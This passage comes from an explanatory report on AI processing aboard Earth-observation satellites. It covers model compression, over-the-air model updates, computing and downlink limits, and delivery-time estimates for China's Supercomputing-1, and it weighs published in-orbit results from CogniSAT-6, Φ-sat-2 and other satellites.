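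Another Chinese satellite, launched in July 2026, grades the muddiness of rivers and lakes on board, according to China Science Daily's *国内首颗定量高光谱智算卫星成功入轨* (2026). It sends down only the grades and the detailed measurements for suspicious areas, and computers on the ground do the finer analysis.

When the satellite sends only results, users can check a clip to reject a false alarm, but they can't spot a ship the model missed unless the original picture is kept. The launch coverage doesn't mention this drawback. In Delgado-Rosa and colleagues' design, the satellite immediately overwrites any picture in which it finds nothing. It would be safer to keep the full scene and send it when there is spare time, which is manageable at the camera's 4-metre resolution.

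### Shrinking the model

A model that runs easily in a data centre can be too large for a satellite. Delgado-Rosa and colleagues chose a chip with 8 megabytes of fast internal memory. One model they considered took up 189 megabytes, so most of it would have had to rely on slower parts of the computer. They chose YOLO11n instead, a detector of about 5 megabytes.

The simplest way to shrink a model is to store its numbers less precisely, which engineers call quantisation. A model normally uses 32 bits for each number. Using 8 bits limits each number to 256 possible values, but the model takes a quarter of the memory and runs much faster on chips built for 8-bit numbers. If the values in one layer range from −2 to 2, the software rounds each one to the nearest of 256 levels spaced about 0.016 apart. To find the right range, engineers first run a small set of typical pictures through the model.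 If those pictures contain no snow or bright desert, the range may be too narrow, and the model will handle such scenes badly.

Halving the precision barely affects the results. When Du and colleagues went from 32 bits to 16, none of their scores changed by more than about a fifth of a percentage point. Going down to 8 bits is riskier, but Delgado-Rosa and colleagues' chip supports only 8 bits.

Pruning removes the parts of a model that contribute least. It works best when engineers remove whole filters, the groups of numbers that look for one pattern. Removing scattered individual numbers leaves fewer numbers in the model, but most chips run it no faster, as *Satellite Intelligence* (2026) explains. *TinyML Enhances CubeSat Mission Capabilities* (2026) describes a gradual method in which engineers remove some filters, retrain the model briefly so that it recovers accuracy, and repeat, then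 convert the remaining numbers to 8 bits.

In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a large "teacher" model. Du and colleagues started with a 1.2-gigabyte model for analysing satellite pictures and trained a 73-megabyte student, about a sixteenth of the size. The student performed about as well as the original on five tasks, including finding clouds, floods and landslides. *A Benchmark Study of Neural Network Compression Methods for Hyperspectral Image Classification* (2026) found that distillation beat the standard pruning methods at classifying land cover. Engineers can also combine the methods by distilling a model, then pruning the student and reducing its precision.

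Thind and colleagues mention another option, in which a program tries many network designs and looks for ones that run well on the satellite's chip.

### Updating the model by radio

The Kanyini results explain why a satellite's models need updates after launch. No pictures from a new camera in orbit exist before launch, so its first models have to be trained on other satellites' pictures or on simulations. If S·AIDC started this way, it would need to collect pictures from Supercomputing-1, label them, retrain its models and send up the new versions. That could be one ordinary reason it has shown no results yet.

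Sending data up to a satellite is usually slower than sending it down. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured about 12 megabits per second up to a working satellite and nearly 100 down in *Resource-Aware Parameter-Efficient Model Adaptation for Onboard High-Dimensional Data*. At 12 megabits per second, an old 528-megabyte model takes 5.9 minutes to upload, which is most of a good pass. Du and colleagues' student model would take about 50 seconds, and YOLO11n less than 4 seconds. For one satellite with a small model, upload time isn't much of an obstacle. An operator with a thousand satellites would have to repeat the upload for each one or pass the update from satellite to satellite.

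Engineers can also send only the changes. Much of a neural network consists of large tables of numbers, or matrices. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original matrix W alone and adds the product of two much thinner ones:

new W = W + B × A

If W has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it contains 100 million numbers. B could have 10,000 rows and 8 columns, and A could have 8 rows and 10,000 columns, for a total of 160,000 numbers. At 32 bits per number and 12 megabits per second, sending W takes about four and a half minutes, while sending B and A takes less than half a second. Zhang and colleagues propose a variant for cameras that record hundreds of colours. In it, the satellite sends down a few new pictures, computers on the ground calculate B and A, and the satellite adds the result to its model.

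*Efficient Adaptation of Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation in Space Applications* (2025) describes a related method that inserts small modules into the network. Engineers can rank the modules by usefulness and send only the most useful ones.

The software around the model needs updates too. *SateLight* (2025) describes a system that compares the old and new versions on the ground, sends the differences to the satellite and rebuilds the new version on board. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Infrastructure in Space* that the system cut transmission time by 57% on average on the Chinese satellite BUPT-2 and rebuilt every update correctly. A faulty update could still disable a satellite, and nobody can go there to repair it. *Adaptive and Robust Image Processing on CubeSats* (2025) describes a pipeline that reduces this risk by isolating its modules from one another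 and from the satellite's other systems.

### Whether computing power limits the job

The amount of computing needed to search one scene is easy to estimate. Assume that:

- the scene has 5,000 × 5,000 pixels and makes 100 tiles,
- a small detector needs 10 billion operations per tile,
- the computer has a peak speed of 40 TOPS but achieves only 10% of it.

Searching the whole scene then takes 1 trillion operations. The computer performs 4 trillion a second, so the search takes a quarter of a second. With 121 overlapping tiles, the search takes 0.3 seconds.

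Tianzhi-2D, a 19 kg Chinese satellite launched in early 2023, already had a 40-TOPS computer, according to Science and Technology Daily's *天智星座：剑指分布式太空超算集群* (2026), so that capacity is not unusual for a small satellite. A central switch connected its computing engines to its other components, and they shared one memory space, so data didn't have to be copied between processors. The satellite could also receive new software in orbit. According to nanosats.eu's *Tianzhi-2 D Spacecraft*, the software that controlled its orientation ran on the same shared computer instead of a separate one.

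Such a computer could run eleven models on every scene and still keep up with the camera, because the satellite takes 2.8 seconds to pass over 20 km of ground and each search takes a quarter of a second. Operators typically run several models on each picture to look for different things, according to *EarthSight* (2025). For only one model, a peak of about 4 TOPS would be enough. Limits on power and heat may prevent the computer from working at full speed for long, but such a short search uses little electricity and produces little heat.

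Real systems are often slower than this estimate. Delgado-Rosa and colleagues expect their 4-TOPS chip to process 25 to 30 large tiles a second, which would cover the example scene in about a second, but they haven't flown it. Ubotica says that CogniSAT-6 found every ship in a 20 × 40 km area near Jeddah within 90 seconds. That area contains only about 30% more pixels than the example scene, yet the search may have taken some 300 times as long per pixel as estimated. Ubotica doesn't break down the time, but reading the image from memory and preparing it probably took some of it, and the chip may have been much slower than 40 TOPS. On a ground copy of Kanyini's computer, which has an older chip, Du and colleagues' much larger model took about nine minutes to process 88 tiles.

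Even nine minutes of on-board processing is short compared with waiting hours for a ground station, and if a station is already in view, a data centre can process the image instead. A more powerful computer than Tianzhi-2D's would make little difference in either case. Computing power has not been the limiting factor in finding ships or mapping floods with a 4-metre camera since at least 2023.

Large vision-language models can describe a picture in words or answer questions about it without separate training for each kind of object. According to *China tests AI satellite swarm for space-based computing* (Seibo, 2026), the Three-Body satellites carry a remote-sensing model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In November 2025 it surveyed 189 square kilometres of north-west China and identified stadiums and bridges under heavy snow.

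A model of this kind divides a picture into small patches and performs roughly two operations per parameter on each patch. If a 500 × 500 pixel tile makes about 1,000 patches, an 8-billion-parameter model needs 16 trillion operations per tile. At 10% of its peak speed, the 40-TOPS computer would take 400 seconds to process the 100-tile scene, instead of a quarter of a second, and writing the answers would add more time. The model would also fill 8 gigabytes of memory even at 8 bits per parameter. A sensible compromise is to search all 100 tiles with a small detector and pass only the interesting ones to the large model, which would take 20 seconds to process five tiles.

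Newer satellites carry larger computers for such models. Chenguang-1, launched in July 2026, has a server with eight processor cards. Cheng Bin of Tsinghua University told the Global Times that the server could comfortably run common models such as DeepSeek (*在太空完成数据处理，“算力上天”让卫星更智能*, 2026). But overheating can interrupt long runs. Li and colleagues describe a vision-language model in orbit that had to resume where it had stopped after such an interruption.

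Radar is also demanding, because a computer has to construct the picture before it can analyze it. A radar satellite sends out pulses and records the echoes, and the computer combines thousands of echoes for each point on the ground. According to Huxiu, one of the radar satellites launched three days before Supercomputing-1 can do this in orbit and then look for targets in the picture.

Forming a radar image can take relatively few operations. A recording of 8,192 × 8,192 samples needs about 20 billion with an efficient method, far fewer than the ship search, and about 2 trillion with a slower but more exact one. But the arithmetic must be precise, usually 32-bit, and each copy of the data takes up half a gigabyte of memory. TOPS ratings normally refer to lower-precision arithmetic, so a satellite with a high rating could still be slow at forming radar images.

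## How the result gets from the satellite to the user

On-board analysis can shrink the 110-megabyte example scene to less than a megabyte, but the satellite must still send the result, such as a fire alert, before anyone can use it. The available routes differ in how much data they can carry, how long they take and where they work.

### Ground stations

The simplest route is a radio link at the next pass. Its weakness is the wait for that pass, since radio is already quick enough for one picture. The example scene would take 3 seconds to send at the 300 megabits per second assumed earlier, and a quarter of a second at 3.6 gigabits per second, the record for a direct radio link from an Earth-observation satellite. DAICHI-4, a Japanese radar satellite launched in 2024, holds that record, according to JAXA's *Guinness World Records™ Recognizes “DAICHI-4”’s Data Transmission as the World’s Fastest*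 (2025).

If the satellite's memory holds more data than it can send in one pass, it can also send its small results first and leave the raw pictures for later. Guangming Daily's *太空互联网离我们还有多远？“在轨AI”把算力搬上天* (2026) reports that less than a tenth of useful satellite data reaches the ground, though it gives no source for the figure. An operator who already knows which picture is urgent can have the raw version sent first instead, so on-board analysis helps most when nobody knows, for example, which of a thousand pictures contains a fire.

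Adding ground stations shortens the wait, especially if they are at high latitudes. A satellite in a sun-synchronous orbit passes near both poles on every orbit, so a station in the far north can contact it far more often than one in China or Japan. The two stations JAXA uses in Japan receive data from DAICHI-4 three or four times a day, while those it uses at Esrange in northern Sweden and Inuvik in northern Canada can receive data about once every 100 minutes. The satellite needs no new equipment, but the operator has to rent or build antennas abroad and send the data home over ground networks.

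The user can also receive the result directly. Pengcheng Nanke-1, which shared Supercomputing-1's rocket, is meant to test this. The 150 kg satellite carries a 5G base station and a core network, the part of a phone network that manages connections and normally sits on the ground. In 马 (2026), *将5G网络“大脑”搬上天，鹏城首发星成功发射*, Ren Jiadong of GalaxySpace, one of the satellite's developers, described how it should work. The on-board computer analyses a picture and passes the findings to the core network. A user with a terminal for the Ka band, a range of high radio frequencies, can then look them up much like a web page. For a wildfire, the satellite would confirm the fire and calculate the burning area, and the user could request the original picture.

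This could work well for people close to what the satellite photographs. When the satellite passes overhead and photographs a fire near Nairobi, it stays in view of a fire crew in Kenya for about four more minutes. If the analysis takes two minutes, the crew could receive the result before the satellite is out of view. An official in Beijing would still have to wait unless someone in Kenya forwarded the result. The crew would also need a suitable terminal, as an ordinary phone would not work.

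None of this has been tested yet. 付 reports that the satellite will test its 5G equipment, AI computer and laser downlink at separate times. It is the first of nine planned satellites, according to China Science Daily's *“鹏城首发星”暨“鹏城南科一号卫星”成功入轨* (2026), and the researchers also want to test whether handling 5G traffic on board reduces delays. None of the launch reports describes a similar direct service on Supercomputing-1.

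### Relays through other satellites

A relay satellite receives data from an imaging satellite and passes them to the ground. Many relays are in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km above the equator, where a satellite circles the Earth once a day and so stays above the same point. One geostationary relay has a line of sight to a satellite at 500 km for about 60% of the time on average, and three evenly spaced relays can cover it all the time. The signal takes about a quarter of a second to go up to the relay and down again.

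Japan's imaging satellite DAICHI-4 uses a laser terminal to send data at 1.8 gigabits per second to a relay satellite about 40,000 km away, according to JAXA's *World's First Successful Transmission of Huge Volume Mission Data* (2025). Japan's previous radio relay transmitted at 240 megabits per second. For the first image sent by laser, DAICHI-4 observed for about 30 minutes as it crossed the Arctic, Europe and Africa. JAXA received all the data in one transmission, whereas sending it directly to the ground would have taken several passes.

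The laser beam is only about 500 metres wide when it reaches the relay, so each satellite has to aim with an error of less than a thousandth of a degree while both are moving at kilometres per second. This requires an expensive terminal, which also uses some of a small satellite's mass and power. China's own geostationary relays, the Tianlian satellites, serve its space station and other spacecraft, but nobody has said that Supercomputing-1 can use them.

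Satellites in low orbit can also pass data to one another until it reaches one that has a ground station in view. IEEE Spectrum reports that in March 2025 two satellites from the Beijing company Laser Starcom exchanged data at 400 gigabits per second across 640 km. The difficulty is having enough satellites rather than fast enough links.

Two satellites at 500 km lose sight of each other when the Earth gets in the way. If the beam has to stay at least 100 km above the ground to clear the atmosphere, they can be up to 39 degrees apart, measured at the centre of the Earth:

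- A complete ring needs 360 ÷ 39, or at least ten satellites.
- With ten satellites, neighbours are about 4,200 km apart, more than six times the distance in Laser Starcom's test.
- At 640 km apart, the ring would need 68 satellites.

A signal could travel halfway round the ten-satellite ring in less than a tenth of a second, not counting the time each satellite takes to pass it on. S·AIDC's planned thousand satellites would be more than enough for several such rings. But getting the links to work after launch takes time. Sixteen months after the twelve Three-Body satellites launched, Guangming Daily reported that six were linked and three could share a computing job.

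An operator with only one satellite can rent a relay instead. In August 2026 the Canadian company Kepler announced that its low-orbit laser relay was serving paying customers. Kepler has tested links to more than ten optical ground stations on several continents, according to its *Kepler Delivers Optical Infrastructure for Real-Time Space Operations* (2026). A customer's satellite needs a compatible terminal, and Kepler's tests follow a standard from the US military's Space Development Agency, so a Chinese operator is unlikely to become a customer.

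### Short messages

A satellite that sends only a few coordinates can use a much simpler relay, such as BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system, which also carries short text messages. Its regional service allows about 14,000 bits per message, or 1,000 Chinese characters, but covers only China and the surrounding area. The global service allows 560 bits, or about 40 characters. A message should normally arrive within about a minute.

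A hundred-byte ship record is 800 bits, too long for one global message, but it can be encoded in fewer bits. Locating a ship anywhere on Earth to within about 5 metres takes 22 bits for latitude and 23 for longitude. Another 4 bits can give the ship's class and 7 can give the model's confidence, for a total of 56 bits per ship. One message can therefore hold nine ships and the time of the picture.

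Larger items quickly become impractical:

| Item | Size | Global BeiDou messages |
|---|---|---|
| Nine ships and a time | Up to 560 bits | 1 |
| One image clip | 45 kilobytes | About 640 |
| The whole example scene | 0.9 gigabits | About 1.6 million |

The strongest practical argument for on-board analysis is that its results can be sent over a BeiDou link, which could never carry a raw image. However, the user gets a list of positions with no picture to check them against. BeiDou also limits how often a terminal can send, and a terminal on a satellite has to correct for the change in radio frequency caused by its speed. None of the reports about Supercomputing-1 mentions a BeiDou terminal on board.

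CogniSAT-6 already does something similar over a link to other satellites. According to Castro Traba and colleagues, it sends the positions of ships as soon as it finds them. When it photographs the same port again, it sends the positions of only those ships it couldn't match with the first picture, because the link's capacity is limited and users are interested in movement.

### Laser downlinks

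A laser can also send data straight to the ground, usually much faster than radio. In January 2026 the Chinese Academy of Sciences reported a peak of 120 gigabits per second from its radar satellite AIRSAT-02 to a station on the Pamir Plateau in Xinjiang. Aerospace Information Research Institute's *China Hits 120 Gbps in Satellite-to-ground Laser Communications* (2026) reports that engineers doubled the previous speed of 60 gigabits per second by changing the satellite's software. The longest continuous connection lasted 108 seconds and carried 12.656 terabits, an average of 117 gigabits per second.

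That equals about 14,000 of the example scenes, which a 300-megabit radio would need nearly twelve hours to send. This is a large improvement for an operator with far more data than its radio can carry, and it weakens the argument that satellites must analyse pictures on board because they can't send them all. Pengcheng Nanke-1 is due to test a similar link at 100 gigabits per second. Chang Guang, the company behind the Jilin imaging satellites, reached that speed with a truck-mounted station in late 2024, according to The Star's *China beats Starlink to hi-res space-ground laser transmission at 6G standard* (2025).

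For a single urgent picture, though, the laser saves only about three seconds. The satellite still has to be in view of the station, and the sky has to be reasonably clear, because cloud blocks the beam. The institute says its connection attempts succeeded more than 93% of the time, but doesn't say how many were made in cloudy weather. A high, dry plateau is also a favourable place for a station. Floods and typhoons tend to come with cloud, so an emergency service can't rely on a laser alone.

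Chinese researchers working on even faster lasers also plan to combine them with radio. They tested a terabit-per-second system on the ground near Beijing, the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reported. Radio usually reaches about 10 gigabits per second at most, but it works in more kinds of weather, so they plan to use it for urgent data.

Lasers can also connect high-orbit relays to the ground. Researchers held a two-way link of 1 gigabit per second between Yunnan province and a satellite up to 40,740 km away for more than three hours, according to Xinhua's *China achieves breakthrough in high-orbit satellite-ground laser communication*. With such a relay, transmission isn't limited to the short time a low-orbit satellite takes to pass over a ground station, but clouds can still block the laser.

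### Testing "hours to minutes"

The effect of on-board analysis depends on which route it is combined with. There are three cases to compare:

- **A:** the satellite sends the raw image at the next pass, and a data centre analyses it.
- **B:** the satellite analyses the image and sends the result at the next pass.
- **C:** the satellite analyses the image and sends the result through a relay at once.

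The assumptions are the same as before, with a satellite at 500 km and ground stations only at Beijing and Kashgar. The satellite takes one picture, of Henan, while the Beijing station is in view. It takes the other, of the Indian Ocean off Kenya, just after the morning passes over China, as it did the earlier picture of Nairobi. It then has to wait about five and a half hours for the next pass.

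Suppose the raw picture is ready to send one minute after the camera takes it, and the on-board result is ready after two minutes. Assume also that processing on the ground takes 10 minutes including any queue, a relay takes one minute, and forwarding the result to the user takes one more minute. The radio transmission takes a few seconds at most, so it makes no difference to the totals. Times in the table start when the camera takes the picture.

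| Picture and case | Data leave the satellite | Analysis finishes | User has the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henan, A | 1 min | 11 min | 12 min |
| Henan, B | 2 min | 2 min | 3 min |
| Henan, C | 2 min | 2 min | 4 min |
| Indian Ocean, A | 5 h 30 min | 5 h 40 min | 5 h 41 min |
| Indian Ocean, B | 5 h 30 min | 2 min | 5 h 31 min |
| Indian Ocean, C | 2 min | 2 min | 4 min |

Over Henan, on-board analysis cuts the response time from 12 minutes to 3. Over the Indian Ocean, on-board analysis without a relay shortens a response time of nearly six hours by only 10 minutes, or about 3%. The result is ready two minutes after the picture is taken, but it then stays in memory for more than five hours. Cutting the response time to minutes there requires a relay.

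On-board analysis is much faster if the ground system is slow. With a two-hour queue at the data centre, the Henan picture would take 2 hours and 2 minutes to analyse on the ground and deliver, compared with 3 minutes using on-board analysis. So a satellite without a relay can cut the wait from hours to minutes if its targets are near a station and the old delay was on the ground. S·AIDC may have had a service like that in mind. But a faster data centre would remove most of the same delay.

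On-board analysis could even delay the result for Henan. The satellite flies south in daylight and leaves the Beijing station's usable view about three minutes after it photographs the province. The on-board result in the table makes that pass with only a minute to spare. If the analysis took nine minutes, as it did on the ground copy of Kanyini's computer, the result would miss the pass and have to wait about an hour and a half for the next one, while the raw image would have reached the ground during the first.

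Reading the picture out of the camera can also take too long. Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues (2025) report in *Flight of Dynamic Targeting on the CogniSAT-6 Spacecraft* that this normally takes minutes on CogniSAT-6. They looked for ways to shorten it to seconds, such as reading only some of the pixels or colours. A sensible operator would let the satellite send the raw picture immediately if a ground station is in view and the on-board result might come too late.

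Two other arrangements would deliver the result from the ocean picture sooner. A station in northern Canada could receive the picture about an hour after exposure, so the user would have the result in about 1 hour and 11 minutes even with all the analysis done on the ground. The station would save four and a half hours, far more than the 10 minutes saved by the on-board computer. A fast relay like DAICHI-4's could send the raw picture immediately, and a data centre could deliver the result 13 minutes after exposure. The relay therefore accounts for nearly all of the improvement in case C. The on-board computer saves another nine minutes and, more importantly, makes the result small enough to send through a cheap, slow relay.

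### Measured delivery times

These timelines are estimates. Measured times from a satellite with a relay would be better, but they are hard to find. JAXA gives the speed of DAICHI-4's relay and the length of the observation, but not how long the image took to reach a user. Castro Traba and colleagues say, as S·AIDC does, that sending results instead of images cuts response times from hours to minutes. Their experiments measured how well the software matched ships between pictures, and they don't report when anyone received a result.

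The American radar company Capella launched a satellite with a laser terminal in March 2026, hoping to avoid waits of several hours for a ground station. Defense Daily's *Capella Prepares to Validate Mynaric Optical Terminal on Latest SAR Satellite* describes the company preparing for tests at 2.5 gigabits per second. In June, Jewett (2026) reported in *Capella Validates Mynaric Optical Terminal on Latest SAR Satellite* that Capella had validated the terminal. Computer Weekly's *Open Cosmos takes Earth observation into near-real time* (2026) reports that in July the satellite maker Open Cosmos announced new satellites designed for near-real-time delivery, which is a goal rather than a measured result.

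One published Chinese time comes from the imaging satellites Dongpo 13 and 14, which sent their first pictures 1.5 hours after launch in July 2026. This was a national record, according to Mo and Li (2026) in *Chinese commercial satellites set record with 1.5-hour image delivery*. But the 1.5 hours include the flight into orbit and the time it took to get the satellites working, so the figure is a poor guide to how long a user would normally wait for a picture.

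### Which case fits Supercomputing-1

On the published evidence, Supercomputing-1 is designed for case B. Only 快科技's mention of laser links suggests case C, but it probably refers to the planned constellation.

Chinese experts also tend to associate the largest time savings with a network of satellites. In Global Times' *China’s ‘star compute’ project completes AI model training tests in orbit*, Xie Lina of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, said that computing satellites linked by laser to data-collecting satellites could cut the time for disaster warnings from several hours to seconds.

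The Shanghai Securities News lists distant seas among the places where China lacks real-time processing, and marine resource exploration among Supercomputing-1's uses. Without a relay or an overseas station, the satellite would save the least time over those seas.

S·AIDC could settle the question by publishing, for a single picture, where and when the camera took it, when the on-board computer finished processing it and when the user received the result. A ten-minute response for a picture of Henan would prove little, because the ground route could be almost as fast. The same response time for the Indian Ocean picture would be strong evidence of a relay, but only if S·AIDC also published the locations of its ground stations, since an antenna in East Africa could receive the result just as quickly.

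## What on-board processing has achieved in orbit

In the 2000s, NASA's EO-1 satellite could detect events of scientific interest in its own images and change what it sent to the ground. *SAT-Edge-Agent* (2026) counts it as a precedent for today's AI missions. ESA's Φ-sat-1, launched in September 2020, used a neural network called CloudScout to detect clouds, so that the satellite could discard images too cloudy to use before sending the rest. Li and colleagues say this reduced the load on the downlink but don't say by how much.

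Other test beds flew around the same time. ESA's OPS-SAT, launched in 2019, let engineers run neural networks in orbit and retrain one, according to *Learning in Orbit* (2026). The Italian company D-Orbit used its ION satellite for similar work on cloud detection and disaster response. More recently, Du and colleagues ran their compressed model on Kanyini and on IMAGIN-e, a computing module on the International Space Station.

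Cloud filtering is fairly forgiving because clouds are large and common, and a cloudy picture kept by mistake wastes only a few seconds of transmission. Later experiments have tested harder tasks, such as choosing where to point the camera or reporting what is on the ground, but there is less published evidence for these.

### Choosing where to point the camera

Dynamic Targeting, developed at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), needs a computer on board. The satellite looks ahead along its track, finds the clouds and points its camera at a gap between them before reaching it.

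The first flight test took place in mid-July 2025 on CogniSAT-6, the small satellite with 5-metre pixels that other researchers used to find ships. It has only one camera, which has to look ahead and then take the final picture. Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues (2025) set out the steps in *Dynamic Targeting on CogniSAT-6*:

1. The satellite tilts forward by 40 to 50 degrees and photographs the ground about 500 km ahead.
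2. While it tilts back, a neural network on its Myriad X chip marks the clouds in the picture.
3. The software averages the cloud along the direction of flight, which gives one value for each position from left to right.
4. It finds the strip with the least cloud and looks up the sideways tilt for that strip in a table calculated on the ground.
5. The satellite photographs the strip as it passes over.

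All of this takes 60 to 90 seconds. A ground station could help only if it were in view at the time, so over most of the planet the satellite has to make the choice itself.

The flights exposed some practical problems. The camera records its colours one after another, and at a tilt of 50 degrees they no longer lined up, which caused errors in models that compare colours. The team switched to a model that uses a single black-and-white band. The ground at the equator also moves 42 km in 90 seconds as the Earth rotates, so the engineers had to correct the sideways tilt to compensate.

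Within days of the first test, NASA JPL (2025) said in *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth-Observing Satellites Smarter* that cloud avoidance was proven. The team had flown eight tests by the end of August. But neither JPL's statement nor the team's slides include a measure of how much clearer the pictures were than ordinary ones taken straight down. The team could work this out by comparing the chosen strip with the one directly under the satellite's path in the look-ahead pictures.

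*Demonstrating Onboard Inference for Earth Science Applications with Spectral Analysis Algorithms* (Zilberstein, Candela and colleagues, 2025) reports pre-flight accuracies of 97% for clouds, 87% for surface water and 99.9% for heat sources such as fires. Each model took about half a second per input on the Myriad X. But the researchers measured accuracy on the ground with other satellites' images, and their models used colour and near-infrared bands, so the figures don't apply to the single-band model that flew.

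The Japanese greenhouse-gas satellite GOSAT-2 had already used a look-ahead camera to avoid clouds, according to Chien and colleagues. JPL's advance was to do this with a neural network on a briefcase-sized satellite that had no separate look-ahead camera. JPL's next project, FAME, is meant to connect more than 50 satellites, according to Open Cosmos (2026), so that a discovery by one can be used to direct another's camera.

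### Software that runs correctly and gives wrong answers

ESA's Φ-sat-2, launched in 2024, is a useful comparison for Supercomputing-1 because each of its pixels covers 4.75 metres on the ground. Its camera records eight bands, including near-infrared. Its processor is a Myriad 2, an older chip than the one in CogniSAT-6. *Onboard Marine Anomaly Detection on Φsat-2*, by Szywala, Goudemant and colleagues (2026) from the French research institute IRT Saint Exupéry, describes a detector for unusual patches of sea.

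The software cuts a picture into tiles of 32 × 32 pixels and drops those without enough sea. A small neural network reduces each remaining tile to 16 numbers, and a statistical model of normal sea scores how unusual those numbers are. This part needs no examples of pollution, which helps because good examples are scarce. Another model then labels the pixels of unusual tiles as oil, algae, sediment or plain sea. The team estimated that processing a full picture would take about five minutes.

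Before launch, the team trained the software on Sentinel-2 images altered to look like Φ-sat-2's. The table gives the detector's precision (the share of its alerts that were right) and recall (the share of real targets it found).

| Target | Test pictures | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algae | Simulated | 83% | 64% |
| Sediment | Simulated | 67% | 55% |
| Oil | Simulated | 4% | 3% |
| Algae and sediment, after retraining | Real | 100% | 89% |

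The team had expected trouble with oil, because the camera doesn't record the short-wave infrared light that helps to distinguish it from water.

The engineers then checked that the software ran properly on a ground copy of the satellite's systems, where its labels differed from the reference result in only 0.04% of pixels. It later processed several pictures in orbit. But when the team tried it on two real Φ-sat-2 pictures, it flagged large areas of ordinary sea as unusual and labelled most of them as sediment.

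One likely cause was a difference in units. The simulated pictures recorded reflectance, the fraction of sunlight that a surface sends back, while the real ones recorded the amount of light reaching the camera. The team had rescaled the real values to the same range, but that wasn't enough. Φ-sat-2's pixels are also much finer than Sentinel-2's.

Retraining on 16 real pictures produced the much better scores in the last row of the table. These scores come from only eight test pictures, two of which contained algae or sediment. The team had also made the scoring more lenient where the boundary between clear and cloudy water was uncertain, and it scored each stage as if the previous one had made no mistakes. The three stages had recalls of 90%, 89% and 94%, so if their errors were independent, the whole chain would detect about 75% of its targets.

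In October 2026, about two years after launch, the team had still not uploaded the retrained version, which was its next step. That version's good scores were obtained on the ground, while the version that flew mistook ordinary sea for sediment.

Szywala and colleagues distinguish functional validation, which checks that the software runs and produces the expected output, from scientific validation, which checks that its answers are true. Announcements that a model has "run successfully in orbit" are often evidence only of functional validation.

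### Why accuracy changes after launch

A model can also make mistakes on images from a camera it was trained for, because it performs worse when the places and conditions differ from those in its training images. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *In-Orbit Computing for Remote Sensing*, mention changes in region and season as well as in sensor. For example, a ship detector trained on open water may mistake small rocky islands for ships. Zilberstein and colleagues warn that snow and shorelines can look like cloud.

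Haze and an ageing camera can change the colours themselves. Many methods for mapping floods use a simple index:

water index = (green − near-infrared) ÷ (green + near-infrared)

Water reflects very little near-infrared light, so its index is usually above zero, while most land has an index below zero. A dry road that reflects 8% of green light and 9% of near-infrared has an index of about −0.06, so the software classes it as land.

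- Thin haze scatters extra light into the camera, especially at shorter wavelengths. If it adds 4 percentage points to green and 2 to near-infrared, the index becomes +0.04.
- If the camera's near-infrared detector loses 15% of its sensitivity, the 9% reads as 7.65%, and the index becomes +0.02.

In both cases, the software reports a flood on a dry road. Engineers can correct for ageing by photographing a target of known brightness and updating the calibration. Haze is harder to correct for because it changes from picture to picture.

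CogniSAT-6's software partly corrects for haze and ageing with a method that takes little computation. It stretches each colour band so that a value near the darkest in the picture and a value near the brightest always map to the same two numbers. This exactly cancels haze or ageing that affects the whole picture evenly. It doesn't help with patchy haze, and it can exaggerate slight differences in a picture of nothing but calm sea.

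### Results known mainly from press reports

The Three-Body satellites, which Zhejiang Lab developed, have far more computing power than Φ-sat-2, but much less has been published about the accuracy of their image models, including the 8-billion-parameter model that surveyed a snow-covered city. Science and Technology Daily dates that survey to 10 November 2024, six months before the satellites launched, but Seibo and EHangzhou give the correct year, 2025.

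The survey covered 189 square kilometres, less than half the area of the 20 km square used in the earlier examples, and stadiums are large targets. Snow makes the result more interesting because it changes how almost everything looks. But the reports don't give the number of stadiums and bridges in the area, how many the model missed, or how many false detections it made. Without those numbers, the survey is evidence only that a large model can run in orbit and find some structures under snow.

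In early February 2026, three of the satellites tested water monitoring together. They collected and processed data, passed it between satellites, ran a model and sent the result to the ground. According to Science and Technology Daily, the model identified important bodies of water even though they were frozen. The test covered every step that S·AIDC's planned constellation would need, but the newspaper does not report the model's accuracy or the time from image to result.

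The Three-Body team can at least correct its models quickly. It uploaded the model for the water test after launch, and *建在太空的人工智能基础设施* (江, 2026) reports that the team can now deploy or update a model within two days.

The Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications has a server on each of two satellites, BUPT-2 and BUPT-3. In April 2026, People's Daily Online's *中国が独自開発した宇宙サーバー、軌道上運用で一連の成果* reported that the servers had run stably for nearly a year. It also reported a 50-fold gain in the efficiency of obtaining information from images and a 56.54% cut in transmission delay.

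The 50-fold gain comes only from a press article, which doesn't define "efficiency" and attributes the gain to cooperation between the satellite and the ground. If a satellite sent only the 2% of its pictures that contained everything a user wanted, the user would get 50 times as much useful information per megabyte. That would be valuable, but individual answers wouldn't necessarily arrive sooner.

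Sharing the work with computers on the ground makes sense because models small enough for a satellite tend to be less accurate. In a ground test described in *Enabling Near-realtime Remote Sensing via Satellite-Ground Collaboration of Large Vision-Language Models*, a 2-billion-parameter model correctly answered 55.9% of questions about satellite pictures, compared with 68.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model.

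The 56.54% figure is a saving on software updates, not on sending images down. Li and colleagues attribute it to BUPT-2, but *SateLight*, the original paper, measured it against the best existing method in a simulation with ten applications. The researchers then tried the system on BUPT-2 as a separate case study.

*SateLight* also gives typical upload speeds of tens to a few hundred kilobits per second, far below the 12 megabits per second used in the earlier examples. At 200 kilobits per second, Du and colleagues' 73-megabyte model would take about 49 minutes to upload, or roughly a day's worth of passes. Sending only the differences between the old and new models might not help much after full retraining, which can change nearly every number in a model.

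Commercial operators have also published little about accuracy. Planet's Pelican-2 imaging satellite, launched in 2025, carries an NVIDIA Jetson computer for analysing data on board, according to *Learning in Orbit*. The American company Loft Orbital has disclosed more. ChatAI's *AI-Powered Satellite Finds Targets on Its Own in First-Ever Orbital Breakthrough* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemma 3 model, running on Loft's Yam-9 satellite, searched images for features that researchers described in ordinary language, but it gives no accuracy figure.

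Loft has also agreed to test an Australian application that looks for small plumes of wildfire smoke. Loft Orbital's *Loft and SmartSat CRC Partner to Demonstrate Wildfire Detection Application* (2026) describes the project as a demonstration of early detection, so it could eventually be a good test of the kind of service S·AIDC promises.

### What 99% accuracy can mean

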